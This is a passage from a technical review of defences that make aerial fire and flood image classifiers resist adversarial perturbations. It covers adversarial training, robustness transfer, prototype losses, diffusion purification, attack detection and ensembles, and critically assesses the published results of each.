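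## Adversarial training and other changes to training

Adversarial training, the most direct way to make a detector resist altered images, includes such images in its training data. Kose and Zhou appear to have published the only test of it on a classifier of fires and floods in aerial images. They report at least 75% accuracy under attacks that reduced their undefended classifier to nearly chance accuracy. Some of their figures contradict one another, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the improvement itself.

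### The training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst version of each image within the perturbation budget:

min over θ of E [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E stands for the average over the training images. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so trainers approximate it with an attack, usually PGD:

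1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and run T steps of PGD on each image.
3. Keep the perturbed images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the correct labels.
4. Take the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the old ones were aimed at weights that have since changed.

A picture of a fire that PGD has pushed towards "normal" therefore goes back into training with the label "fire".

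Some trainers mix in clean images to protect accuracy on ordinary pictures. Mygdalis and Pitas (2023), in *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness*, write the mixed loss as

λ · L(x, y) + (1 − λ) · L(x′, y)

where x is the clean image, x′ is the perturbed one, and λ sets the weight of the clean images.

The main practical drawback of adversarial training is the computation it requires. Each PGD step takes about as much work as one ordinary weight update, so training with ten steps takes about 11 times as long as ordinary training. If half of the images stay clean, training takes about 6 times as long with ten steps and 16 times as long with thirty. Training one model for each of the 45 PGD settings that Kose and Zhou list would take about as much computation as 495 ordinary training runs.

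Adversarial training does not slow down the finished network, which suits the small computers on drones. Kose and Zhou warn that the number of PGD steps affects inference time on a drone, but this defence uses PGD only during training.

### Why clean accuracy tends to fall

The linear fire classifier from the explanation of FGSM shows where the accuracy goes. Let s be its score, and let y be 1 for a fire image and −1 for any other. For this classifier the inner maximum has an exact solution, because the worst perturbation lowers y · s by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The training loss becomes

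log(1 + exp(−(y · s − ε Σ|wᵢ|)))

In the earlier example, the score was 2.20 and the penalty ε Σ|wᵢ| was 2.36, so the classifier got the image wrong under attack. Training can reduce the penalty only by shrinking the weights, and it shrinks them most for pixels whose evidence is too weak to justify their share of the penalty. The classifier then loses that evidence, which was still useful on clean images.

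Adversarial training may make a detector overlook thin smoke in unaltered pictures. Suppose the smoke brightens the ground by 6 levels out of 255, and the training budget is 8 levels. The attack can erase this brightening from the smoke images and add it to the clear ones, while the labels stay the same, so the network learns to ignore faint brightening. A flame 100 levels brighter than its surroundings is not affected this way. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a fire detector, but it is a reason to compare the training budget with the faintest signal the detector has to find.

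Adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean images, by amounts that vary widely in published work. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, cite drops on such images of up to 20% in accuracy for adversarially trained networks and 36% in mean average precision for one object detector. They also point out that robustness takes much more training data than ordinary accuracy does. The standard set of small photographs for robustness research has 60,000 images, while a team working with aerial pictures may have only a few hundred labelled ones.

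### The defended disaster classifier

Kose and Zhou trained a ResNet-50 on the same balanced subset of AIDERv2 as before, with half of the training images clean and half perturbed by PGD. For training, they reused the budgets, step sizes and step counts from their attack experiment, and they trained each model for 20 epochs.

The defended classifier correctly classified 364 of 400 clean test images (91%), compared with 373 for the undefended one. Accuracy in some individual classes changed by more than the average. The table gives the defended classifier's percentage accuracy under attack.

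| Steps and budget | α = 0.001 | α = 0.004 | α = 0.008 | α = 0.010 | α = 0.020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps, ε = 4/255 | 87.2 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 82.5 |
| 10 steps, ε = 8/255 | 86.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| 10 steps, ε = 16/255 | 85.1 | 83.2 | 82.0 | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| 20 steps, ε = 4/255 | 86.0 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 80.3 |
| 20 steps, ε = 8/255 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.7 | 78.2 |
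| 20 steps, ε = 16/255 | 83.4 | 80.3 | 78.8 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| 30 steps, ε = 4/255 | 85.0 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 80.2 | 78.2 |
| 30 steps, ε = 8/255 | 84.1 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 78.9 | 76.5 |
| 30 steps, ε = 16/255 | 81.5 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 76.2 | 75.0 |

The improvement looks large. The attack setting that reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 21.00% left the defended one at 76.2%. The lowest accuracy in the table is only 16 points below the clean accuracy.

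### Figures that do not fit together

It is unclear how many models Kose and Zhou trained. They write that each combination of three budgets, five step sizes and three step counts was a separate training experiment, which would make 45 models, but they give the total as 30. They report one clean accuracy, 91%, without saying which model it belongs to. They also do not say whether they tested one model against all 45 attacks or tested each attack on the model trained with the same settings.

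Some of the percentages also can't come from a single test on 400 images. One image is worth 0.25 percentage points, so a correctly rounded figure can't end in .1, .4, .6 or .9, but 85.1, 83.4, 84.1, 86.1 and 78.9 do. All 45 figures for the undefended classifier are exact multiples of 0.25. Averaging two test runs would explain the five values, but the paper mentions no repeated runs.

A more serious problem is that scores in the first column of the table differ when they should match. At ten steps with α = 0.001, the three budgets amount to the same attack, as the undefended classifier's identical scores showed, but the defended scores are 87.2%, 86.5% and 85.1%. The two larger budgets should also match at 20 and 30 steps, but those scores differ by 1.9 and 2.6 points. A random starting point could cause such differences, but the attack on the undefended classifier apparently did not use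 one, and the paper describes the attacks in the two tests as identical.

The published accuracies do not fit well with either reading of the experiment, that each attack was run against a separately trained model or that all were run against the same one. Training runs vary by chance even with the same settings, so using separate models could make the scores uneven. Yet the defended classifier's accuracy falls in all 96 comparisons where the attack's budget, step size or step count goes up by one level, sometimes by as little as 0.6 points, or two to three images. Using one model would remove the variation between training runs, but the undefended classifier was a single network, and its accuracy still rises or stays the same in 24 of the same 96 comparisons.

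The title describes the defence as "curriculum-based". In machine learning, a curriculum starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones, for instance by allowing larger perturbations as training proceeds. The method section, however, describes only a fixed half-and-half mixture and fixed attack settings for each model.

The paper also defines the attack success rate differently in two places. One definition is the share of attacked images that the model gets wrong, which ranges from 12.8% to 25%. The other is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack, which ranges from 3.8 to 16 percentage points.

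### How far to trust the result

The test would have been too easy even if the table had been consistent. Kose and Zhou tested the defended classifier only against PGD, the attack it had trained against, with step counts and budgets from the same short list. They did not run an adaptive attack or AutoAttack. Going from 20 to 30 steps lowered the classifier's accuracy by another 1.0 to 2.3 points at every setting, so PGD had not reached its full strength. More steps might lower accuracy much further, as they did for Gu and colleagues' street-scene model.

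The half-and-half mixture is another reason for caution, because segmentation models trained this way held up badly when Halmosi and colleagues tested them. That failure may not carry over to a classifier with four quite different classes, which is easier to defend than a model that segments street scenes with many small objects.

The defended disaster classifier was also trained on only 3,200 images, yet it supposedly kept at least 76.5% accuracy at a perturbation budget of about 8/255. Mądry and colleagues' method kept 47% on small photographs at the same budget, after training on tens of thousands of images. The disaster classifier's pretrained weights and smaller number of classes could explain part of the gap.

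Adversarial training probably made this classifier harder to fool with ordinary PGD, because it nearly always has that effect in similar experiments on other images. The 75% figure is much less certain. It should not serve as a minimum for fire and flood classifiers in general, or as a benchmark for comparing defences, until someone repeats the experiment with one identified model, a larger test set and a stronger attack. Publishing the predictions for each image would probably resolve most of the inconsistencies.

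### Robust training for drone maps

The closest test on segmenting drone images uses ordinary scenes. In *Evaluating and Improving the Local Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, a bachelor's thesis written at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany, Hirsch (2025) applied robust training to UPerNet, a common segmentation network. The images came from AeroScapes, a set of 3,269 drone images with every pixel labelled, according to Dataset Ninja.

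Hirsch reports significantly better robustness to white-box attacks with no loss of baseline performance. The thesis's public abstract includes no figures for either claim, so the size of the gain is unclear. The result is plausible, since segmentation models that start from an adversarially trained encoder can keep nearly all of their clean accuracy on everyday photographs. However, Croce and colleagues found that earlier attempts at adversarial training for segmentation were weak or "even completely non-robust", so Hirsch's baseline performance may be unchanged because the defence did very little.

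As a second check, Hirsch extended a score called CLEVER to segmentation. CLEVER estimates how large a perturbation has to be before the label can change. If the correct class leads another class by a margin m, and the margin can shrink by at most K for each unit of perturbation, then no perturbation smaller than

m / K

can change the label. For the linear fire classifier, m is 2.20 and K is the sum of the absolute weights, about 150.5, so the limit is 0.0146, or 3.7 brightness levels. This agrees with the earlier result that a change of 4 levels was enough to flip the label.

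K is unknown for a deep network, so CLEVER estimates it from the gradients at many random points near the image, and the result is not a proof. It is also not fully independent of the attacks, because both depend on gradients. If the training had merely made the gradients small near each image, PGD would stall and CLEVER would also give a high robustness score.

Researchers are still looking for better attacks to train segmentation models with. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* that existing methods use only the global meaning of an image. They use general images, and nobody seems to have published adversarial training for flood or burnt-area mapping.

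### Borrowing robustness from another network

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation to repeat for every new dataset, so some researchers try to transfer robustness from a network that already has it. Rogannagari and Islam (2025) do this in *MTFM* for aerial scene classification, using land-use classes that include no disasters.

Their method uses two finished networks as teachers. One has had ordinary training and the other adversarial training, both on a large source dataset. A smaller student network then trains on the target dataset. The two datasets have different classes, so the student cannot copy the teachers' labels. Instead, it learns to produce similar features, the lists of numbers that a network computes just before its final decision. Small additional layers convert all the features to the same length. With S for the student's features and T for a teacher's, the loss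 is

L = 0.2 · L_CE + λ₁ · (1 − cos(S, T₁)) + λ₂ · (1 − cos(S, T₂))

L_CE is the usual cross-entropy on the target labels, T₁ is the ordinary teacher and T₂ is the robust one. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Each teacher's weight λ is its share of the total mismatch, so the teacher that the student resembles less gets more weight. For example, mismatches of 0.1 and 0.3 give weights of 0.25 and 0.75.

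The attack was a square patch designed to make the classifier choose a particular wrong class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a ResNet-50 on the scene dataset AID, with patches covering about 2%, 5% and 8% of the image. In the last two rows, the robustness comes from PatternNet, another set of aerial scenes. "Fine-tuned" means a network adversarially trained on PatternNet continued its training on AID.

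| Training | Clean | 2% patch | 5% patch | 8% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.73 | 24.78 | 10.44 | 3.97 |
| Adversarial, on AID | 84.87 | 69.20 | 58.50 | 45.93 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.07 | 73.05 | 72.56 | 69.33 |
| Two teachers | 88.23 | 82.06 | 77.17 | 76.97 |

The student with two teachers lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy, half as much as the network with direct adversarial training, and was far more accurate with the largest patch. It also took less time to train, not counting the time spent training the robust teacher, which can be reused for many students.

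The ranking of the two methods depends on the source dataset. When the robustness came from EuroSAT, a set of Sentinel-2 satellite images, simple fine-tuning did better than the two-teacher method under the largest patch (81.52% versus 76.66%) but had lower clean accuracy (88.0% versus 90.01%). A fire service that wanted to use either method would have to try more than one source dataset.

The attacker in these tests knew the dataset and the type of network but not the defence, and computed the patches on the ordinary model. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore come from patches that transfer badly to a network with different weights. That could also help explain why networks that never saw an attacked AID image did better than one that trained on them. An adaptive attacker would compute the patch on the defended student, which could then perform much worse. Testing an ordinary network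 that had first trained on PatternNet without any attacks would also help show how much the change of starting point does on its own.

Direct adversarial training was also at a disadvantage here. It used changes across the whole image, limited to 0.2, or 51 brightness levels, while the test used small patches with no such limit. This mismatch partly explains the poor result in the table.

### Random patches and hidden backgrounds

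Wang and colleagues leave computed attacks out of training altogether. Their task is to detect cars from a fixed camera high above a street, with fewer than 1,000 training images, and the attacker puts a printed patch on a car's roof. Training has three phases:

1. The detector trains on ordinary labelled images.
2. Everything outside the labelled boxes turns black, and a patch of random pixels covers the centre of each car. The detector has to recognise a car from what remains.
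3. The original images return alongside the black ones, so that the detector does not learn to treat anything that isn't black as a car.

The boxes are already in the training data, so the method needs no additional labels. It kept the detector's average confidence on clean images above 0.90, and under attack, confidence was up to 0.32 higher than with other defences. Confidence is the score the detector gives a car, not the share of cars it finds, so these figures are not comparable with accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the defence and had the trained weights, a stricter evaluation than the one used for the two-teacher method. Tests with printed patches confirmed the gains.

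The small training set makes this approach attractive for disasters, where labelled images are scarce. It resembles the untested proposal to paste small clouds into the training images of smoke detectors. But cars are solid and have clear edges, while a box around smoke also contains the trees behind it, so blackening everything outside the box would remove only part of the background. It might also remove useful context, such as a chimney showing that a plume comes from a factory. The method targets patches, so it may do little against a faint perturbation across the whole image.

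### Pulling each class towards a prototype

Another family of methods, called geometric regularisation, changes the loss to control how the network arranges its features. Ordinary training only requires the features of fire and flood images to lie on the correct sides of a boundary, and many may lie so close to it that a small shift moves them across. If the fire images form a tight group far from the flood images, a larger shift is needed.

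Mygdalis and Pitas (2022), in *Hyperspherical class prototypes for adversarial robustness*, give each class a sphere in the space of features. The centre, a, is the prototype of the class, and both the centre and the radius r change during training. If g(x) is the list of features for image x, the central part of the loss is

L = Σⱼ max(0, −yⱼ · (rⱼ² − ‖g(x) − aⱼ‖²))

yⱼ is 1 for the image's own class and −1 for every other class. Suppose that the sphere for fire has r² = 4. A fire image at a squared distance of 5 from the centre is outside its sphere and adds 1 to the loss. At a squared distance of 3 it adds nothing. A flood image at a squared distance of 3 is inside the wrong sphere and adds 1. Training also shrinks the spheres.

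The 2023 version by Mygdalis and Pitas, called ROCC, adds two terms that control the directions of the features within a class. Training takes much less computation than adversarial training because it doesn't require computing attacks. Mygdalis and Pitas advise adding the loss at intermediate layers, and say that placing it nearer the input improves robustness but reduces accuracy.

The argument's weak point is that the spheres limit distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels, and a deep network can turn a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Tight, well-separated classes help only if training does not also increase this amplification, and the loss above does not prevent that increase.

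Mygdalis and Pitas tested ROCC on three sets of small images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain everyday objects in 10 and 100 classes, and SVHN contains house numbers. They used a PGD attack with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, and computed it on an ordinary ResNet-101. Each cell gives percentage accuracy on clean images, then under attack. Centre loss and PCL are earlier methods of the same kind, and HCP is the 2022 version.

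| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.36 / – | 74.04 / – | 96.23 / – |
| Centre loss | 93.77 / 57.60 | 69.75 / 40.40 | 95.90 / 86.59 |
| PCL | 92.30 / 61.61 | 68.19 / 42.55 | 95.37 / 84.94 |
| HCP | 93.31 / 60.67 | 72.83 / 46.92 | 95.85 / 86.50 |
| ROCC | 94.46 / 65.09 | 73.62 / 44.97 | 96.31 / 86.92 |

ROCC improves accuracy on clean images in two of the three sets and lowers it only slightly in the other. The robustness it adds is harder to judge, because the ordinary network was used to compute the attack and so has no score under attack. A second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, would have shown how many of these perturbations fail to transfer even without ROCC. The results also depend heavily on which network is used to compute the attack. On CIFAR-10, ROCC's accuracy was 65.09% against perturbations computed on the ordinary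 network and 83.34% against those computed on HCP.

Mygdalis and Pitas chose transferred attacks because a defence cannot resist them just by hiding its gradients. That reason is sound, but these attacks don't test the defence against an attacker who has the defended network's weights. The 2022 paper does report a significant gain against white-box attacks without harm to clean accuracy. *Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes for Adversarially Robust Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (2025) more cautiously combines prototypes with adversarial training, so that the network learns well-organised features and also trains directly on adversarial examples.

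### What became of the plan for fires and floods

TEMA, the EU project on wildfire and flood mapping, intended to use this idea. Mureddu and Paciaroni's conference overview *TEMA* (September 2023) lists "geometric training regularizers" among the project's methods for making neural networks more robust.

That plan seems to have produced no published results. The project's summary on CORDIS mentions "robust fire detection" but gives no scores under attack. None of the many publications that CORDIS lists for the project refers to adversarial attacks or geometric regularisation in its title. Heydari and colleagues, who include both designers of ROCC, study flood and wildfire models for drone imagery, but they focus on explaining a model's decisions to emergency workers.

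The published tests of the method therefore use images of everyday objects and house numbers. *Intermediate toolset for robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI* (Halimi, Holohan and colleagues, 2023) presents the same results for AI4Media, an EU project on the media industry, and suggests using the method in fake-video detectors.

Disaster images may suit the method less well. Images of the same house-number digit look much alike, whereas the "normal" class of a disaster dataset includes towns, forests and farmland. Pulling all of these towards one prototype could make the network discard useful differences. Using several prototypes for the normal class might solve this. To produce a map, the loss would also have to apply to the features of single pixels or small areas, and pixels at a fire's edge mix two classes.

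### Does robust training help in unfamiliar places?

For most fire and flood services, an unfamiliar landscape is a more common problem than an attacker. A model trained on fires in one country may have to work in another with different vegetation, soil and light. Adversarial training would be easier to justify if it also helped models work in new landscapes.

*Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing* (2021) starts from the view that attacks are not a threat in most uses of satellite and aerial images, and tests whether defences are still worthwhile because they reduce overfitting or help networks cope with new regions. In experiments on public remote sensing datasets with adversarial training and a related form of regularisation, robustness to attacks was unrelated to either benefit.

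Rogannagari and Islam's results fit this conclusion, although they were not looking for it. They fine-tuned adversarially trained ResNet-50s from two source datasets on each of two target datasets. On UCM, a small set of aerial scenes, clean accuracy was 92.85% with one source and 82.7% with the other, compared with 88.09% for ordinary training. On AID, it was 78.07% and 88.0%, compared with 91.73%. Starting from an adversarially trained model therefore improved clean accuracy in one case out of four. Differences between the source datasets may account for much of this pattern, so the results are only weak evidence about the effect of robustness itself.

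Wang and colleagues suggest that such results may occur because ordinary adversarial training mostly defends against unrealistic changes to irrelevant parts of the image. They argue that training on realistic changes to the object itself should improve both robustness and accuracy on new images, as earlier research has found in simple problems. Their detector did well with this approach, but it was tested on cars seen by a fixed camera, which is weak evidence for how a flood model would perform in a new country.

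The objection does not apply where an attack is a real concern, because adversarial training is meant to resist attacks. But it removes one of the main arguments for using the method elsewhere. A fire service mainly worried about unfamiliar terrain would probably gain more from labelled images of more places.

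## Purification, attack detection and ensembles

Some defences leave the fire or flood detector's weights unchanged. Purification cleans each image before the detector receives it, an attack detector rejects images that look altered, and an ensemble combines the outputs of several networks. All three did well in published tests on aerial images. But none of those tests clearly used an adaptive attack, which is designed to defeat the specific defence being tested, so the results probably overstate the protection.

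### Adding noise and taking it away

The most studied purifiers use a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise. To train one, researchers add random noise to clean images and have the network predict the noise they added. Purification then works as follows:

1. Mix the incoming image with random noise.
2. Run the diffusion model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean-looking image remains.
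3. Pass that image to the unchanged detector.

With x′ for the incoming image, the mixture after t noise steps is

xₜ = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · r

Here r is a random number for each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a common schedule of 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, a is about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast. If the model scales pixel values from −1 to 1, as is usual, the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 brightness levels, which hides a perturbation of 8 levels. The model then builds a plausible image from what remains. Because it was trained only on clean images, it is unlikely to rebuild the perturbation.

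Savva and colleagues point out that this approach needs no retraining of the detector and copes with unfamiliar attacks. However, the right amount of noise is hard to choose. *NADD* (2026) explains that too little leaves the perturbation in place, while too much removes image content and causes new errors.

### Why thin smoke could disappear too

Purification noise also covers faint detail that belongs to the scene. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) criticises existing purifiers for adding the same amount of noise everywhere, which damages normal pixels along with altered ones. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) argues that existing purifiers disrupt image content too much.

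The size of a smoke plume probably matters as much as its brightness. If smoke brightens the ground by 6 levels and the noise is 41 levels, averaging over a patch of 20 × 20 pixels reduces the noise to about 2 levels, so the smoke is still detectable in principle. Averaging over 5 × 5 pixels leaves about 8 levels of noise, which hides the smoke. A new fire's small, thin plume could therefore be missed while a large one is still detectable. A flooded ditch one or two pixels wide has the same problem, because there are few neighbouring pixels from which to recover it.

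The diffusion model fills such gaps with whatever its training images make likely. If most of those images showed healthy forest and dry roads, it would tend to fill the gaps with the same. All of this is inferred from how the method works, and nobody seems to have tested it by purifying clean fire or flood images and counting what disappeared.

*Divide and Conquer* proposes adding more noise to the pixels that most influence the detector and less to the rest. For a fire detector, the most influential pixels would probably include the smoke.

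### Purifiers tested on aerial scenes

VisionGuard, from the GuardAI project, is a diffusion purifier meant for drones. It removes noise with DDIM, a faster method that can skip most of the steps. Pikoulis and colleagues tested it on the ordinary aerial scenes of AID. The table gives accuracy as a percentage. CW is an attack that looks for a very small change to the image that will produce a wrong label.

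| Attack | No defence | VisionGuard | Standard diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.14 | 70.86 | 71.15 |
| FGSM | 5.91 | 60.18 | 64.43 |
| PGD | 0.00 | 63.01 | 65.91 |
| CW | 0.00 | 64.00 | 62.74 |

VisionGuard nearly matches standard diffusion and prevents most of the errors that PGD would otherwise cause. However, it lowers accuracy on unattacked images by 16 points. With the purifier running, PGD lowers accuracy further by about half that amount.

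An earlier purifier came from Yu, Ghamisi and Xu, who later attacked the change-detection networks. In *Universal Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing Based on Pre-trained Denoising Diffusion Models* (2023), they trained one diffusion model per dataset and used it against seven attacks. On AID, it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under iterative FGSM from 0.00% to 56.44%, compared with 96.36% on clean images without the purifier. They do not report accuracy on purified clean images, so the purifier's effect on accuracy when there is no attack is unknown.

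The method of Yu and colleagues needs attacked images to set its noise level, so their description of it as needing no information about the attack is only partly true. It tries twelve noise levels on 100 attacked images and picks the one whose purified images are most similar to clean training images, as measured using the classifier. A fire service would not have 100 such images for an attack it had not seen before.

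The purifier also worked less well when Yu and colleagues trained it on a dataset of aerial scenes other than AID. The ResNet-18 then classified only 37.40% of the attacked AID images correctly. A purifier trained on one country's landscapes might do similarly badly on another's.

Their segmentation tests are closer to flood detection. On aerial images of the German town of Vaihingen, the purifier raised one network's F1 under the CW attack from 46.01 to 61.95, compared with 67.10 on clean images. On satellite images of Zurich, the purifier sometimes lowered the score. Under one black-box attack, it reduced the same type of network's score from 47.93 to 42.72.

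Yu and colleagues warn that very bright pixels, like some in the Zurich images, can make noise removal uneven. Flames are extremely bright in shortwave infrared, so this could be a serious weakness in a purifier for fire imagery.

### Did the attacks go through the purifier?

Yu and colleagues computed their white-box attacks on the classifier alone. Disrupting these perturbations is an easy test for a purifier because they were not designed to get past it.

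The GuardAI report does not describe how Pikoulis and colleagues computed the attacks for VisionGuard's aerial scores. The scores suggest that they also computed them against the bare classifier. FGSM does more damage than PGD to both purified versions, although PGD is far stronger against the undefended network. This reversal is a common sign of a weak test, and it would make sense if the attacks ignored the purifier, since one large FGSM step may survive the added noise better than PGD's finely adjusted changes. The same reversal appears in their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, where VisionGuard kept 68.5% accuracy under FGSM and 82.38% under PGD.

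The only VisionGuard test that Savva and colleagues describe as adaptive used photographs of faces, with a network that decides whether a person is smiling. The attack, BPDA+EOT, combines the workarounds described earlier for defences without a useful gradient and for random defences. Under this attack, VisionGuard kept 78.40% accuracy, a smaller version of it 74.31%, and standard diffusion 55.73%. Savva and colleagues present the smaller version's improvement over standard diffusion as a gain in robustness.

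Pikoulis and colleagues instead attribute it to VisionGuard's noise removal, which contains no randomness. They write that this "effectively masks the gradient landscape" and so defeats the attack's approximation. They are describing gradient masking, so the better score may show only that this attack is poorly suited to VisionGuard.

Lee and Kim showed how large the error can be by attacking several purifiers on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, first with BPDA and then with gradients computed through the purifier itself. Computing gradients through every noise-removal step takes too much memory, so where necessary they used a version of the process with fewer steps. The table gives percentage accuracy under attack.

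| Purifier | BPDA | Gradients through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45 | 46.84 |
| GDMP | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| ADP | 66.91 | 33.48 |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.18 | 0.00 |

DiffPure is the standard diffusion purifier. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's designers originally reported 70.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Lee and Kim measured 46.84% using PGD with 200 steps, averaging each gradient over 20 random draws. When they ran AutoAttack, the standard test for classifiers, they measured 63.60%, so that test is too weak here. *ADBM* (2024) later tested DiffPure with the DDIM method that VisionGuard uses and found accuracy between 42.16% and 49.02%, depending on the amount of noise.

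Lee and Kim also compared DDIM with the slower, random method and found DDIM less robust with 100 noise steps (37.15% against 44.77%) and about equal with 200. These results give little support to the idea that removing the randomness makes a purifier much harder to attack.

Purification gives some protection, since an undefended network would score close to zero under these attacks. But VisionGuard's score of 63.01% on aerial scenes should count as an upper limit until someone repeats the test with gradients computed through the purifier.

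### Keeping detail can keep the attack

Making the purifier stay closer to the original image could preserve thin smoke, but Lee and Kim's results suggest that it may also weaken the defence. They tested GDMP with and without a guide that rewards similarity to the incoming image. The guide raised clean accuracy from 87.70% to 93.75%, but accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 38.44% to 6.88%. Accuracy under BPDA hardly changed (75.23% and 74.02%), so a team that tested only with BPDA would have adopted the guide as an improvement.

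Pikoulis and colleagues plan to guide VisionGuard with the edges in the image. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) already uses edges to guide a one-step purifier. Edges carry less information than the whole image, so they may let less of the attack through. They might also help more with the outline of a flood than with smoke, which often has no clear edge.

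### Cutting out patches

Some purifiers remove a suspicious object instead of faint noise. SaliSAM, also described in the GuardAI report, needs no training. It finds the region that most strongly activates the detector, cuts it out and fills the hole from its surroundings. It restored the correct result in 78% to 89% of successful patch attacks on photographs of people, and in 37% to 75% of those on photographs of everyday objects. It caused errors on 1.0% and 2.4% of clean images, respectively.

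In a picture of a small fire, the flames should activate a fire detector more strongly than any other region, so SaliSAM might cut them out and replace them with trees. Its low error rate on clean photographs of people is weak evidence that it would avoid this mistake. Testing it on clean fire images would be simple.

### How long it takes on a drone

Pikoulis and colleagues timed the purifiers on a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer suited to drones, using high-resolution face images. Standard diffusion took 214.4 seconds per frame, VisionGuard about 7.6, and the smaller version about 3.1. The smaller version is a network with 20 million weights, trained to copy the noise predictions of a network with 114 million.

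The aerial results do not include this faster version, so its speed and VisionGuard's aerial accuracy were measured on different networks. On CIFAR-10, the faster version was less accurate than the full VisionGuard, with 80.63% instead of 89.83% on clean images and 63.64% instead of 82.38% under PGD.

Taking three seconds to purify each frame may be acceptable for a drone on patrol, because a fire changes little in that time, but large images would take much longer. If the face images measured 256 × 256 pixels, the usual size for this kind of test, one FloodNet image of 3,000 × 4,000 pixels would need 192 tiles, or about ten minutes. Shrinking the image first would avoid the wait but blur the narrow stretches of water that the map is meant to show. DiRecNetV2, the small disaster classifier, needs only milliseconds per image on a newer Jetson, so the purifier would use almost all the computing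 time.

Faster purifiers exist, but there seem to be no published tests of them on disaster images. Lei and colleagues report that their one-step method takes 0.1 seconds per image on everyday photographs, though it may be slower on a drone's computer. *LightPure* (2024) is up to ten times faster than earlier purifiers and runs on a Jetson Nano.

A separate GuardAI method, also called LightPure, does not use diffusion. It splits an image into broad shapes and fine detail, weakens the faintest fine detail, and uses a small network to restore some of what was lost. It processed 17 driving scenes a second. Smoke usually appears as a broad, smooth brightening, so this method might preserve it better than a narrow, low-contrast strip of water, though this is again an inference.

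### Detecting an attack instead of removing it

An attack detector leaves the image alone and estimates whether someone has altered it. Bouhlal and Brust, in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, built one for a network that outlines ships in satellite images. They ran the network on a Jetson AGX Orin and compared three sources of evidence:

- properties of the image, such as brightness, fine texture and how much JPEG compression changes it
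- the network's output probabilities and running time
- the computer's temperature, memory use and power consumption

A separate detector was trained for each attack. Each test used 3,000 clean and 3,000 altered images, and the table gives the number of errors. The perturbation budget was about 5 brightness levels for FGSM and about 25 for PGD.

| Evidence | FGSM missed | False alarms, FGSM detector | PGD missed | False alarms, PGD detector |
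|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 6 | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Network | 1,267 | 724 | 183 | 750 |
| Computer | 1,570 | 1,458 | 1,578 | 1,447 |

Attack detection based on image properties had false-alarm rates of 0.47% and 0.23%, compared with about 25% for detection based on the network's behaviour. Detection based on readings from the computer itself did no better than chance, probably because those readings also reflect everything else the machine is doing.

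Satellite operators may not know which attack to expect. Bouhlal and Brust trained detectors for ten kinds of alteration, including blur, random noise and inverted brightness. Running all ten detectors based on image properties on a satellite could raise false alarms to 75 in 3,000 (2.5%), assuming that no two detectors flagged the same clean image.

The near-perfect scores may also depend on what the images show. Ships mostly sit on open water, where added grain is easy to spot, but it may be harder to spot against the fine texture of a forest. Smoke blurs a scene much as an artificial filter does, so a detector trained to flag blur might reject images that show a fire. A real disaster could also trigger a false alarm in the infrared consistency check.

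Bouhlal and Brust did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker who knew the detector could add its suspicion score to the loss and search for a perturbation that fools both networks. The perturbation might have to be larger, but the published results don't show how much larger.

### What happens to a rejected image

Bouhlal and Brust do not say what a system should do with a flagged image, a decision that may matter more in an emergency than the detector's accuracy.

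With a false-alarm rate of 0.47%, a drone that checks one image a second for attacks would reject about 17 clean images an hour when nobody is attacking it. Losing them does little harm if they are scattered at random, because another image follows a second later. It does much more harm if they all come from one smoky valley, or if they come from a satellite that may not pass again for days. Discarding suspicious images also helps an attacker, who then only has to make a picture of a fire look suspicious, which is easier than making the fire look like ordinary forest.

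A safer rule is to treat a rejected image as an unconfirmed alert. The system would take another picture, use a different sensor if it has one, and send the rejected image to a person along with the detector's label. One drone would generate a manageable 17 checks an hour, but twenty would generate more than five a minute, at a time when trained staff are busy. On a flood map, rejected areas should be marked "unknown", because an ambulance driver would read a blank area as dry.

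### Several networks voting

An ensemble defence relies on perturbations that fool one network often failing to fool others. *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement of UAV-Oriented Automatic Image Recognition Based on Deep Ensemble* (2023) averages the class probabilities of three ResNets (convolutional networks) and three vision transformers, all with only ordinary training.

An example with two classes, fire and normal, shows how this helps and where it stops. Suppose that every network gives a burning hillside an 80% probability of fire, and an attack pushes one ResNet down to 1%. The average is

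(0.01 + 5 × 0.80) / 6 ≈ 0.67

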